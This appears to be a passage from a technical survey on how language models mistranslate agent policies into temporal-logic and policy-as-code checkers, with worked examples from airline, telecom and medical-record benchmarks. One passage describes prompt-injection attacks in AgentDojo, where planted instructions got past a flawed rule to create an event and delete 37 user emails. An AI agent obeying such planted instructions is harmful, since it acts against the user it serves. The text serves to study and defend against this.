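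Short runs show that the missing "until" matters less than one would expect. Here, *release* stands for "single ∨ gps", the event that ends the duty to average. The table adds a version of the reference with weak until, G(dual → (average W release)).

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | GPT-4o | Weak until | Reference (strong until) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dual, average | dual, average | release | accepts | accepts | accepts |
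| dual, average | dual | release | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| dual, average | dual, average | dual, average | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| dual, average | neither | release | accepts | rejects | rejects |

In the third run, the system averages the two angles throughout, and neither exception ever occurs. This satisfies the requirement under the ordinary meaning of "unless". The reference formula rejects the run because strong until requires the system to switch to a single module or regain GPS at some point. The requirement doesn't guarantee that either will happen, and navigation software cannot restore a satellite signal. The reference is therefore wrong to reject this run, which GPT-4o's formula correctly accepts.

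GPT-4o's formula and the weak-until version give different verdicts only in the fourth run, where dual mode ends before either exception occurs. If dual stays true until the release, the two always give the same verdict, because GPT-4o's condition is met at each step before the release and its formula therefore requires the average. If dual mode ends first, for instance because both modules have been shut down, the weak-until version still requires an average of two modules that the system no longer uses. GPT-4o's verdict is easier to defend here too, although an engineer who wanted the averaging to continue after dual mode ends would disagree.

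Flattening doesn't cause an error by itself either. At any single step, (dual ∧ ¬release) → average is equivalent to dual → (average ∨ release), so moving the exception across the arrow doesn't change the meaning. GPT-4o's formula is strictly weaker than the reference, so an evaluator who trusts the reference will mark it wrong. But there is little evidence that GPT-4o mistranslated the clause, and the error is more likely the reference's use of strong until.

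Whether GPT-4o's translation of "unless" works depends on whether the trigger is a lasting state, as in Req02, or an event that lasts for a single step. Ma and colleagues' objection has more force for single-step events. For the policy *after a customer disputes a charge, do not contact them about it unless they write first*, the correct formula is G(dispute → (¬contact W writes)). GPT-4o's pattern gives G((dispute ∧ ¬writes) → ¬contact), which covers only the step when the customer disputes the charge. With one event per step, the agent cannot contact anyone at that step, so the formula is true on every run and the checker never reports a violation.

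### An exception for the moment, or from then on

An "unless" clause can lift a rule either while the exception holds or permanently once it has occurred. In *Do not read out the balance unless the customer is on a secure line*, the prohibition returns if the customer moves to an open line, so the formula is G(balance → secure_line). In *Do not discuss the account unless the customer has answered the security question*, the prohibition ends for the rest of the conversation once the customer answers, so the formula is ¬discuss W answered.

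A translator who confuses a condition that must hold during an action with one that need only have been met beforehand gets a wrong checker. The formula ¬balance W secure_line accepts a run in which the agent starts on a secure line, moves to an open one and then reads out the balance. The formula G(discuss → answered), where "answered" is true only at the step at which the customer answers, rejects every run in which the agent discusses the account at a later step.

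The running example, *do not issue a refund until the user's identity is verified, unless the airline cancelled the flight*, allows three translations of its exception:

- **Cancellation as a momentary event:** G((refund ∧ ¬cancelled) → O verified). The exception applies only if the cancellation and the refund share a step.
- **Cancellation as a current status:** G(refund → (O verified ∨ cancelled_now)). The exception applies for as long as the flight stays cancelled.
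- **Cancellation as a release:** G(refund → O(verified ∨ cancelled)). One confirmed cancellation lifts the rule for the rest of the run.

The user is never verified in the following runs.

| Run | Momentary event | Current status | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancel, refund | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| cancel, reinstate, refund | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| refund, cancel | rejects | rejects | rejects |

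The momentary-event version never applies the exception, even though it contains the word "cancelled" and appears to handle it. Each step has only one event, so a refund and a cancellation never coincide. The checker therefore rejects even the run "cancel, refund", which the clause clearly allows.

The other two readings differ once the airline puts the flight back on the schedule. The working rule in this example requires a verification or a cancellation at some step before every refund, which corresponds to the release reading. The wording of the clause allows either reading, but a finance department would probably prefer the current-status one, because the clause is meant to stop unverified callers from getting refunds on flights that are going ahead.

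"Unless" also leaves open what should happen when the exception applies. The usual logical reading of "A unless B" is ¬B → A, which does not constrain A when B is true. This is normally enough for a prohibition. For example, verification lifts the ban on refunds but does not oblige the agent to pay one. It is often not enough for a duty. A company that writes *charge the change fee unless the customer is a gold member* almost certainly means that gold members don't pay the fee. But if each step is one booking change, G(¬gold → fee) is also satisfied when the agent charges gold members, so the formalization also needs G(gold → ¬fee).

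*LOGicalThought* (2025), which combines language models with logic programs, contains a similar sentence from tax law: a provision applies to Bob for 2017, with Alice as his wife, unless she was not blind that year. The two negatives cancel, which leaves blind → applies. That formula alone does not rule out the provision applying if Alice could see.

### Exceptions that someone has to rule out

A rule can list all the right exceptions and still handle them badly if it requires proof that each one is absent. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) documents this in rules that an LLM agent wrote from the European data protection regulation. One rule, "no_art9_exception", holds only if every condition in a list is met: no vital-interests basis, no legal-claims basis, no substantial public interest, and so on. The agent left the rule's separate field for exceptions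 empty.

The agent confused classical negation, where "no vital-interests basis" is a fact that someone has to establish, with negation as failure, where it counts as true until someone establishes the opposite. Legal reasoning normally uses negation as failure for exceptions, so a party who relies on an exception has to show that it applies. The paper classes the confusion as an inefficiency because its test cases included facts stating that each missing exception was absent, and the rules still reached the legally correct result.

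A live gate rarely has such complete facts. Suppose a translator writes the refund clause as *if the flight is not cancelled, a refund needs verification*, and the gate requires "not cancelled" to be on record. If no tool has looked up the flight's status, the rule does not apply, and an unverified refund goes through. Under negation as failure, the gate treats the flight as not cancelled because no cancellation is on record, and it blocks the refund until the agent verifies the user or finds a cancellation. This difference does not show in the wording of the clause or in a test where every fact is filled in.

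### Exceptions to exceptions

Some exceptions have exceptions of their own. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested frontier language models on legislative text and found that they make errors on clauses of the form "A holds unless B applies, unless C overrides B". The models were applying rules to cases, not writing formulas, so this is only indirect evidence about translation. But a translator also has to work out how the exceptions interact.

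Suppose the airline extends the running example: *do not issue a refund until the user's identity is verified, unless the airline cancelled the flight, unless the customer paid with a voucher*. The airline intends voucher customers to always need verification, even after a cancellation. A refund then requires verified ∨ (cancelled ∧ ¬voucher), where each proposition describes what is known by the time of the refund. A translator can easily drop the second exception, which leaves verified ∨ cancelled, or treat it as another exception parallel to the first, which gives verified ∨ cancelled ∨ voucher. The table shows when each version allows a refund to an unverified user.

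| Flight cancelled | Paid by voucher | Correct | Second exception dropped | Exceptions side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | block | block | block |
| yes | no | allow | allow | allow |
| no | yes | block | block | **allow** |
| yes | yes | block | **allow** | **allow** |

Handling "unless" as GPT-4o did in Req02 would produce the side-by-side version. Each exception moves to the left of the arrow as a negated condition, giving (refund ∧ ¬cancelled ∧ ¬voucher) → verified, which waives verification for anyone who paid by voucher. This form is correct for parallel exceptions, such as those in Req02 or in "except when the airline cancelled or the customer paid by voucher", but it reverses the effect of the last exception when the exceptions are nested.

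The direction of the error also depends on how deeply the exception is nested. Omitting the cancellation exception makes the checker too strong, but omitting the voucher exception makes it too weak, because the waiver then covers people it should not. A reviewer who assumes that a missing exception can only cause false alarms will miss the second case.

*From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) proposes a notation that makes such omissions harder. According to the paper, free-form translations often treat an exception as an optional modifier, and the code written from them silently loses the limit on the rule's scope. The notation therefore records each exception twice. If T triggers the exception, the general rule includes an explicit "not T" and the exceptional rule has T as a precondition, so the two can never apply to the same case. The notation also records the depth of each chain of exceptions: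 0 for a rule without exceptions, 1 for a direct exception, and 2 or more for exceptions to exceptions.

The method splits the voucher clause into three branches. If the airline has not cancelled, the agent must verify the customer. If it has cancelled and the customer did not pay by voucher, verification is unnecessary. If it has cancelled and the customer did pay by voucher, the agent must verify the customer. LOGicalThought instead has the model label each rule and declare which rules override which. Unlike a list of negated conditions, both methods require the model to specify how the exceptions relate, but the model can still get the relation wrong.

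## Misplaced negation and quantifier scope

The scope of a negation is the part of a sentence that it denies. The scope of a quantifier such as "every", "each" or "a" is the part it applies to. Readers of English often rely on common sense to work out both, but in a formula the position of each symbol determines its scope. A translator can therefore represent every word of a clause and still produce a different rule by putting a symbol in the wrong place.

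### "Not" inside and outside an operator

With one message per step, the clause *all messages must not contain card numbers* means that no message contains a card number, or G ¬card. But people also use "all … not" to mean "not all", as in "all that glitters is not gold", and a translator who follows that pattern writes ¬G card. This is equivalent to F ¬card, the same wrong formula that a translator gets by writing "eventually" instead of "always".

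The same error occurs with "until". The correct formula for *no refund until identity is verified* is (¬refund) W verified, where the negation covers only the refund. A translator might instead negate the whole phrase "refund until verified", which gives ¬(refund U verified).

| Run | Correct verdict | (¬refund) W verified | ¬(refund U verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify, refund | complies | accepts | **rejects** |
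| lookup, verify, refund | complies | accepts | accepts |
| refund, verify | violates | rejects | rejects |
| refund | violates | rejects | **accepts** |
| lookup, refund, verify | violates | rejects | **accepts** |

On the run "verify, refund", the formula refund U verified is true because verification happens at the first step, so its negation is false and the checker rejects a compliant agent. On "lookup, refund, verify", the first step is neither a refund nor a verification, so refund U verified is false, its negation is true, and the checker accepts the premature refund.

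¬(p U q) is equivalent to ¬q W (¬p ∧ ¬q). The faulty formula therefore forbids the agent from *verifying* anyone until a step occurs that is neither a refund nor a verification. Most conversations open with a greeting or a lookup, which meets that condition, and from then on the checker accepts whatever the agent does.

### "Not" across "and" and "or"

Negating a list of conditions joined by "or" turns the "or" into "and". Under the airline policy in τ²-bench, a customer can cancel if any of four grounds applies: a booking within the last 24 hours, a cancellation by the airline, a business-class flight, or insurance that covers the reason. Yu and colleagues' compiler turned this permission into a prohibition on cancelling when none of the grounds holds. With the grounds labelled a to d, the blocking condition is ¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d. A translator who negates each ground but keeps the "or" gets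 ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d, which blocks every cancellation that lacks any one of the four. A customer with a month-old business ticket could not cancel, because the booking isn't recent. The compiler avoids this error by treating the whole test as one named condition, "cancellation ineligible", whose code was written by people.

Models can also omit a case when they formalize a negated limit. For "No more than one thread can have the lock", Danso and colleagues give ¬(x1 ∧ x2) as the usual formula, and report that a model instead wrote a longer disjunction of the exclusive cases. The disjunction is correct only if it includes the case in which no thread has the lock. Without it, "at most one" becomes "exactly one". The same error in a policy clause that allows at most one of two discounts on a sale would require a discount on every sale.

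### Propositions written in the negative

A negation can also disappear into an atomic proposition. For the sentence "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute", Danso and colleagues expect ¬p ∧ ¬q, where p is "Mary will join the team" and q is "Mary will play the flute". Several models instead made the entire sentence one proposition, especially when the prompt was short. Whoever labels the steps then has to decide whether the whole sentence is true, which leaves no logic for the checker to evaluate.

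Propositions that stand for the absence of an action, such as no_marketing, fit badly with agent records, which list only the actions an agent took. Suppose a model formalizes *after a customer opts out, send no more marketing* as G(optout → G no_marketing). If the software sets every unrecorded proposition to false, no_marketing is always false, and the checker flags every run with an opt-out. G(optout → G ¬marketing) gives the correct result on the same record.

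In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa count a proposition written in the negative as an error and find eight cases among the formulas they rejected. They also notice that models rarely negate an existing proposition. A model that has defined "connection successful" will often add "connection unsuccessful", and Newcomb and Ochoa warn that this can cause inconsistency if the two are treated as independent variables.

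The problem appears in two clauses that mean the same thing, *send data only if the connection was successful* and *never send data if the connection was unsuccessful*. With the propositions ok and failed, their formulas are G(send → ok) and G(failed → ¬send). Each row below is a step at which the agent sends data.

| ok | failed | G(send → ok) | G(failed → ¬send) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | accepts | accepts |
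| false | true | rejects | rejects |
| false | false | rejects | accepts |
| true | true | accepts | rejects |

Neither formula rules out the last two rows, which should be impossible. If a language model labels the steps, a timeout might get neither label, and "connected after one failed attempt" might get both. The two checkers then give opposite results for the same step. Replacing failed with ¬ok removes both rows and makes the formulas equivalent.

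Reusing the positive proposition can cause errors when it describes an event, however. If ok is true only at the step where a connection attempt succeeds, then ¬ok is also true at steps with no attempt, such as greetings and lookups. *If the connection is unsuccessful, tell the user*, written as G(¬ok → F tell), would then require a message to the user after each of those steps. The formula should also include the attempt: G((attempt ∧ ¬ok) → F tell). Keeping two propositions, ok and failed, is also defensible, provided that the translator adds G ¬(ok ∧ failed) to prevent both from being true at once and someone decides how to classify a timeout.

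### A rule with its polarity reversed

Yu and colleagues' rules express negation through the rule's type, either prohibition or precondition, rather than with a negation sign. Choosing the wrong type or the opposite condition reverses the verdict on every call.

In a development version for a telecom company's policy, one clause required the agent always to make sure that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned it into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent may send one.

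Yu and colleagues discovered the fault by replaying the rule over recorded conversations. In the conversations that an unguarded agent had completed successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A precondition with the same condition would have allowed those 47 and refused the other two, for which the record showed no overdue bill. Payment requests occurred in 49 of the 96 successful conversations, so the inverted rule would have interfered with the decisive step in about half of them.

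A reviewer could easily have missed the inversion, because the rule also covered the tool that resumes a customer's line, and "block while a bill is overdue" is correct for that tool. The rule blocked none of the 44 line-resumption calls in successful conversations.

Yu and colleagues report that when the compiler let the model write rules in free form, the model produced candidates on one domain that blocked the permitted case. They then restricted the model to completing the phrase "block when …" with a condition from a fixed list, such as "user has not been authenticated". A program looks up whether that condition makes a prohibition or a precondition, so the model never chooses the type. They report no candidates with this inversion after the change.

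A fixed list prevents one kind of inversion, the mismatch between a condition and the type of its rule. It does less to prevent a model from picking the wrong condition. "Block when a bill is overdue" is as well formed as "block when no bill is overdue", and the lookup converts either one without raising an error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their checks do not establish that an item in the vocabulary means what the clause means.

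### One confirmation for each change, or one for all

The airline policy requires the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit "yes" before "any actions that update the booking database". Suppose a customer wants a different flight and an extra bag. The agent describes both changes, the customer says yes, and the agent makes them. The run is confirm, write, write, where *write* is a call that changes the database.

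Yu and colleagues distinguish two readings of the clause. On the per-action reading, every write needs its own confirmation, so the second write is a violation. On the batch reading, one confirmation covers all the changes the agent announced, so the run complies.

A translator who reuses the formula for *no refund until identity is verified* gets ¬write W confirm, which restricts writes only before the first confirmation. After the customer confirms anything, the formula permits any number of further writes, including changes the agent never mentioned, so it is too weak on both readings.

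Adding the word "each" to the formula doesn't repair it. "For each write there is an earlier confirmation" is G(write → O confirm), which is only the past-operator form of ¬write W confirm. Nothing in it prevents one confirmation from serving every write. The per-action reading also needs a confirmation to expire:

G(write → Y(¬write S confirm))

Just before each write (Y), the customer must have confirmed something, with no write since (S).

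| Run | ¬write W confirm | G(write → Y(¬write S confirm)) |
|---|---|---|
| confirm, write | accepts | accepts |
| confirm, write, write | accepts | rejects |
| confirm, write, confirm, write | accepts | accepts |
| confirm, confirm, write, write | accepts | rejects |

In the last run, the customer approves two proposals one after the other, and the agent then carries out both. There are as many confirmations as writes, but the per-action formula rejects the run because it tests only whether a write has happened since the latest confirmation. To accept runs like this in general, a checker must compare the number of confirmations with the number of writes. LTL cannot do that without a fixed upper limit, although a program with a counter can. The batch reading cannot be expressed using only *confirm* and *write*, because it depends on what the agent announced, which neither of them records.

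These readings produce the two airline violation rates given earlier, 66.3% per action and 36.8% per batch. Of the 353 database-changing calls that Yu and colleagues examined, roughly 100 are violations under the per-action reading but compliant under the per-batch reading. On the retail tasks, the rate falls from 30.8% per action to 13.6% per batch. The researchers also asked a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge a sample of calls. It used the per-batch reading, which accounted for 24 of its 77 disagreements with their checker.

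Whether their gate appears to help on the retail tasks also depends on the reading. On the per-action reading, the gate raised the share of runs that finished the task without a violation from 41.0% to 47.8%. On the batch reading, the share is 47.1% without the gate, and the gate's gain of 0.7 points is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the successful runs that counted as violating on the per-action reading contained a second write on a single "yes". The gain on the airline tasks is significant on both readings.

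"Each change" also leaves open whether a failed attempt counts. In one airline run, the customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a data-format error, and the agent tried the same booking again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the block, arguing that an agent retrying on its own can drift far from what the customer approved. But the policy requires confirmation before actions that update the database, and the failed call had updated nothing. A gate that compared the retry with the approved booking could have allowed an identical one.

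### Why propositional LTL cannot say "the same reservation"

To make such a comparison, a checker has to track which object each event concerns. Propositional LTL, the kind used so far, has no way to do this, because its atomic propositions cannot refer to objects. The proposition "the agent looks up a reservation" is true or false at a step, regardless of which reservation it was.

Consider *look up a reservation before cancelling it*. The natural formula is ¬cancel W lookup. If an agent looks up reservation A and cancels reservation B, the formula is true, because a lookup came before a cancellation. The word "it" has vanished. A logic with variables can keep it:

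∀x (¬cancel(x) W lookup(x))

This formula means that for every reservation x, the agent doesn't cancel x until it has looked up x. If the system had only three reservations, a translator could get the same effect in propositional LTL with three pairs of propositions (lookup_A and cancel_A, and so on) and three formulas joined by "and". This fails when the agent discovers the reservation numbers during the run, because nobody can list them in advance. Alternatively, program code can compare the numbers and report a single fact, "this cancellation concerns a reservation already looked up", which keeps the formula simple.

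Dropping the object makes this precondition too weak, but it makes some other clauses too strong. The same airline policy limits each reservation to one travel certificate. If the formula omits "each reservation" and allows one certificate per run, it rejects a customer who books two trips and pays for part of each with a certificate. Yu and colleagues' rule avoids this error because the gate applies it to each booking call separately.

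Yu and colleagues found that rules that lose the object of a request can let attacks through. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attackers' instructions in the material an agent reads. Their policy for the travel tasks allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had asked for its title and participants. The compiler tied this clause to a condition that tests only whether the user has requested some change. In one run, the user had asked the agent to send an email, which satisfied the condition, so the gate admitted a planted instruction to create an event about a hotel booking. The clause required a request for this particular event, but the rule accepted any request for a change. Another compilation of the same policy used a condition that does check the title, and it blocks the call. The available conditions were therefore adequate here, and the error came from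 the model's choice among them. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, a similar rule on email deletion let attackers' instructions delete 37 of the user's emails across eight runs.

*Sapien* distinguishes objects by storing the result of a call in a variable that later rules can refer to. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", a policy can require the agent to read the invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay an amount that appears in those invoices. A rule that constrains only the order of the calls would enforce just the first requirement.

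Variables make the bookkeeping harder. One example policy allows an agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, with a mailbox search for each task. After the agent has searched twice, either search could belong to either task. The engine keeps both assignments open until the agent forwards a message, then discards the one in which that message isn't Acme's invoice.

*Sapien* also tested how much its policies restrict an agent that an attacker fully controls. Of 212 attack goals built on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long multi-application tasks, the policies ruled out 64.6%, while plain lists of permitted tools ruled out 32.4%. The comparison measures call order, argument checks and variables together, so it doesn't show how much object identity contributes on its own.

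### Quantifier errors in richer logics

A logic with variables can express "the same reservation", but the translator then has to place quantifiers that English often omits. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) uses the sentence "Green people are blue", which has no word for "all" although its translation needs a ∀. The paper lists missing, misplaced and redundant quantifiers among the syntactic errors that language models make.

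A parser can catch an unbound variable but not a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. Suppose a model translates *refunds need approval* as ∀x (refund(x) ∧ approved(x)). This means that everything is an approved refund, so a single baggage enquiry violates it. The correct version is ∀x (refund(x) → approved(x)).

In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), models translate written explanations into logic for a theorem prover. The paper treats quantifier scope errors as separate from syntax errors and logical inconsistencies. The prover's messages reveal many of the syntax errors, and the method checks for contradictions by using the prover to try to derive "false" from the translated statements. A formula with a misplaced quantifier can pass both checks because it may be grammatical and consistent.

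When a clause has two quantifiers, their order matters too. *Every refund needs the approval of a manager* normally means that each refund needs some manager's approval, possibly from a different manager each time (∀ refund, ∃ manager). Swapping the quantifiers would require a single manager to approve every refund. If Ana approves the first refund and Ben the second, the agent complies with the first version but violates the second, so the swap makes the checker too strong.

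A negation can reverse that effect. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) includes the test sentence "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" and points out that it has two readings. The more natural reading is that each rover can stay out of all hazardous areas. The other is that there is one particular hazardous area that every rover can stay out of. A translator who picks the second reading when the author meant the first produces a requirement that is too weak, because a fleet could satisfy it by avoiding one hazardous area and entering all the others.

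## Dropped preconditions and missing parts of a clause

A formula can have every operator in the right place and still lack part of the rule. The missing part may be a phrase in the clause, such as "within 24 hours" in a refund rule, or a condition from elsewhere in the document, such as a general duty to authenticate callers. It may also be a condition that nobody wrote down because human readers assume it. For example, a refund clause rarely mentions that the booking has to exist. A reviewer can recover the first two kinds from the document, but a translator who supplies an unwritten condition may be guessing.

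### Which way an omission errs

A checker is too weak if its formula is missing a restriction and too strong if it is missing an exception. In a formula of the form G(p → q), the effect depends on which side of the arrow the missing part belongs to and whether "and" or "or" joined it to the rest.

| Clause | Lost piece | Its place in the formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only to the original card and with a receipt | receipt | "and" on the right | too weak |
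| Refund only to the original card or a gift card | gift card | "or" on the right | too strong |
| Refunds to foreign accounts need approval | foreign | "and" on the left | too strong |
| Refunds and vouchers need approval | vouchers | "or" on the left | too weak |

Rules that allow or deny single actions work similarly. In the Datalog policies of Palumbo and colleagues, a rule derives "allow" or "deny" for an action when all the rule's conditions hold. If a condition is missing, the rule applies to more actions, so an allow rule becomes too weak and a deny rule too strong. The airline translation that required a covered reason for every cancellation was too strong because it omitted the condition that the reason matters only for insurance claims.

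### One role kept, the other lost

Requirement 8 in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* concerns calls with several users. Only the user who started the call can talk, and "other users can only listen". Many of the generated formulas covered only the speaker or only the listeners. Of the 30 formulas, 8 were correct, and three of the six models failed in all five attempts.

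If the requirement describes what the system makes possible during a call, a correct checker needs both the speaker half, G(call → starter_can_talk), and the listener half, G(call → (others_can_listen ∧ ¬others_can_talk)).

| During the call | Correct verdict | Speaker half only | Listener half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter can talk, others can only listen | complies | accepts | accepts |
| Everyone can talk and listen | violates | **accepts** | rejects |
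| Starter can talk, others hear nothing | violates | **accepts** | rejects |
| Others can listen, nobody can talk | violates | rejects | **accepts** |

Newcomb and Ochoa expect a correct formula to represent both roles. One could instead read the requirement purely as a ban, because the word "only" in its first half already forbids anyone else to talk. On that reading, G(call → ¬others_can_talk) would cover the whole sentence without representing listening.

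The number of parts in a requirement does not explain the losses. Req 12 contains many propositions, yet 87% of its formulas were correct. Newcomb and Ochoa attribute the trouble with Req 8 to its contrast between different roles' permissions. Models do better when each phrase maps directly to an operator or a proposition, as in a condition followed by a response.

### Whose records, and in what state

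Models also easily drop short qualifiers. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had Anthropic's Claude translate access rules into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine. With one direct prompt, the generated code kept an ownership qualifier such as "their own records" in two of five cases, and a status qualifier such as "pending" in five of nine. A pipeline with a keyword check for these qualifiers kept all fourteen.

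These samples are tiny, but the consequence of each omission is clear. If a rule lets patients read their own records and the code drops "their own", every patient can read every record. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe related faults in which code drops "for their team" or replaces "the assigned nurse" with anyone whose role is nurse. Compiling and style checking don't reveal such faults, and all 77 programs from the direct prompt compiled.

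Eight of the 77 statements were prohibitions, and the direct prompt produced an active deny rule for only three of them. A frequent fault was code that only set the default to "not allowed". Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say that such code fails to prohibit the action, but on its own it still blocks the action because no rule allows it. The omission matters when an organization combines the code with another rule that allows the action, because that permission replaces the default. An explicit denial would still block the action in a system where denials take priority.

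### A condition stated elsewhere in the document

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a prohibition that blocks the flight-update tool for every basic-economy booking. But another clause lets customers change cabin if they keep their flights, even in basic economy, and agents use the same tool for that. When Yu and colleagues replayed the rule over conversations that an unguarded agent had completed successfully, all 15 of its refusals concerned cabin-only changes. They identify four as false refusals. For the other 11, an LLM judge found grounds for refusal that the rule does not encode. The people who wrote the reference rule by hand missed the same exception.

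Whether a translator must copy a distant condition into a rule depends on how the rules combine. Rules that only block can stay separate. If one rule blocks refunds to unauthenticated callers and another blocks refunds on old bookings, a refund has to pass both. With allow rules, meeting any one of them is enough. If one rule allows refunds on recent bookings and another allows refunds to authenticated callers, an unauthenticated caller with a recent booking gets the refund. To prevent this, the authentication condition has to go into the first rule.

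The translator also has to copy any exceptions to a ban. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, these must go in the ban itself because a denial overrides any permission. A separate rule that allows cabin changes would not lift the basic-economy ban.

### Conditions nobody wrote down

The clause *issue a refund only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours* takes three things for granted: the booking exists, it belongs to the caller, and nobody has refunded it already. With x standing for a booking, the literal translation is

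∀x G(refund(x) → within24(x))

This formula accepts an agent that refunds a stranger's booking to the caller, or refunds the same booking twice. A version with the unwritten conditions is

∀x G(refund(x) → (within24(x) ∧ exists(x) ∧ owned_by_caller(x) ∧ ¬Y O refund(x)))

The last part means that no refund of x occurred at any earlier step of the current run. It doesn't cover a refund paid in last week's conversation, so the checker also needs the booking's payment record.

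The same omissions have the opposite effect on a duty. Given the rule *if a customer with a booking under 24 hours old asks for a refund, pay it*, a literal checker flags an agent that rightly refuses a stranger or a second payment. Here the unwritten conditions belong on the left of the arrow, where they limit when the duty applies.

A checker sometimes enforces the existence condition without a separate check. If a caller invents a booking number, there is no booking time on record, so a rule that requires a recent booking blocks the refund, but a rule that prohibits refunds on older bookings does not.

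In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. The policy text omitted some constraints that the server enforced in an earlier system of hand-coded safeguards. To compare their translation with that system, they had a model copy the missing constraints from the server's code. When they replayed recorded runs, 14 of the 29 blocking rules that fired came from that code, and those 14 produced 917 of the 2,758 firings.

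One of the copied constraints requires the agent to have already retrieved the patient's record, which most readers of a medical policy would assume. Another, which fired 280 times, seems from its name to require "stat" (urgent) priority on service requests. That requirement looks like a peculiarity of the server, and a hospital would be unlikely to assume it.

### What to supply and what to ask

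A translator can safely add a condition that no sensible run would violate, such as requiring a booking to exist before the airline refunds it. A translator can also carry over a condition stated elsewhere in the document if it records the source in the rule. Mondl and colleagues label each rule as derived from the policy or from the server code, so a reviewer can tell the two apart.

Requiring the requester to own the booking may be too strict, because a parent, an employer or a travel agent may ask for a refund on a booking in someone else's name, and the airline may want to pay it. Adding "not already refunded" requires a decision about partial refunds, because an airline might refund the fare one day and the baggage fee the next. A translator who adds either condition without asking may block payments that the airline intends to make. The policy's author should decide, and will find it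 easier to answer a question about a concrete case, such as a mother asking for a refund on her son's ticket, than one about the formula.

Some gaps are better left for the user to settle while the agent is running. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that can stop an agent or pause it for approval. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning a son who regularly receives money, but the agent could pay another Bob by mistake. A rule therefore requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. The user can settle this gap because they know which Bob they meant, but a caller who wants a refund on someone else's booking should not decide whether the airline allows it.

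### How much of a policy the rules cover

Wang and colleagues also had o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, write such rules. For simulated household robots, they report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. Precision normally means the share of a checker's alarms that are genuine, and recall the share of violations it catches. Low recall would therefore mean that the rules are too weak and miss many hazards. Wang and colleagues interpret their 70.96% this way, and Yu and colleagues repeat the labels "precision" and "recall".

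However, these labels do not fit the paper's own description. The 95.56% is the share of risky tasks that the rules stopped, which is usually called recall. The rules stopped 215 of the 225 risky tasks held out for testing, so they cannot also have missed 29% of them. The 70.96% also covers harmless versions of the risky tasks and is probably the precision. If the rules raised 303 alarms and 215 were genuine, the precision would be 70.96%, and the rules would have stopped 88 harmless tasks. On this interpretation, false alarms were a bigger problem than missed hazards. For example, one generated rule banned all pouring, including harmless tasks such as watering a houseplant.

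Some of the missed hazards are still clear omissions. A rule against heating unsuitable objects on a stove did not cover a kettle filled with wine. For an agent that runs code, the generated rules stopped 87.26% of risky programs, and some of the others got through because the model had treated only the files named in its examples as sensitive. A driving rule for fog and rain applied the 30 km/h limit only in the fast lane, leaving the other lanes without one.

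Whole clauses can disappear too. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's direct prompt returned code for only 77 of 372 access statements, and their pipeline for 206. Yu and colleagues' compiler proposed rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 retail sections. On the retail tasks, 40 violations got past the gate:

- **No rule for the clause:** 21 broke one of two clauses, on where a refund may go and on exchanging an item for itself. Another 5 broke a requirement to look up the order first.
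- **A rule that covered too few tools:** 13 trace back to a confirmation rule that did not guard the tool for changing a customer's address.
- **An unexplained exception:** the live gate admitted one call that the same rules refuse on replay.

The hand-written checker that measured these violations initially also lacked rules for refund destinations and same-item exchanges. After Yu and colleagues added them, the measured violation rate with the gate in place rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. If a gate and the checker that evaluates it both omit a clause, violations of that clause do not appear in the results.

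A high rate of blocking is not good evidence of coverage, because a checker that blocked every run would have the highest rate. The hand-coded safeguards that Mondl and colleagues used for comparison implement 23 of the policy's 88 rules. On 300 runs of ordinary tasks with those safeguards active, the earlier measure found no violations, while the new rules blocked 167 runs. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to wider coverage. But 85 of the 167 blocked runs were among the 86 in which the agent tried to change a medical record.

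## Overly literal readings and invented constraints

A translator can also put more into a checker than the policy's author meant. An overly literal reading applies a clause to cases that its evident purpose does not cover. An invented constraint has no basis in the policy's text. For example, suppose the clause is *email the customer a receipt for every refund*. A checker that flags an agent for texting the receipt to a customer without an email address is too literal. If the checker also requires a copy for the accounts department, the translator has invented a constraint. Both mistakes usually make a checker too strong, meaning that it flags agents that did nothing wrong.

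Some rules could be classed as either overly literal readings or invented constraints. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires confirmation before any action that updates the booking database, and Yu and colleagues' compiler applied this requirement to six tools. Five of them book, cancel or change a trip, and the sixth sends the customer a certificate. The benchmark lists the certificate tool among those that change stored data, so the clause's wording arguably covers it. But the clause probably exists to stop agents from changing a trip without consent, and few customers would object to receiving a certificate, so this reading would be too literal. If certificates are not part of the booking database, the clause does not cover them and the constraint is invented. The recorded conversations cannot show whether the rule does any harm, because the agent sent no certificates in the runs it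 completed successfully.

### The authentication deadlock

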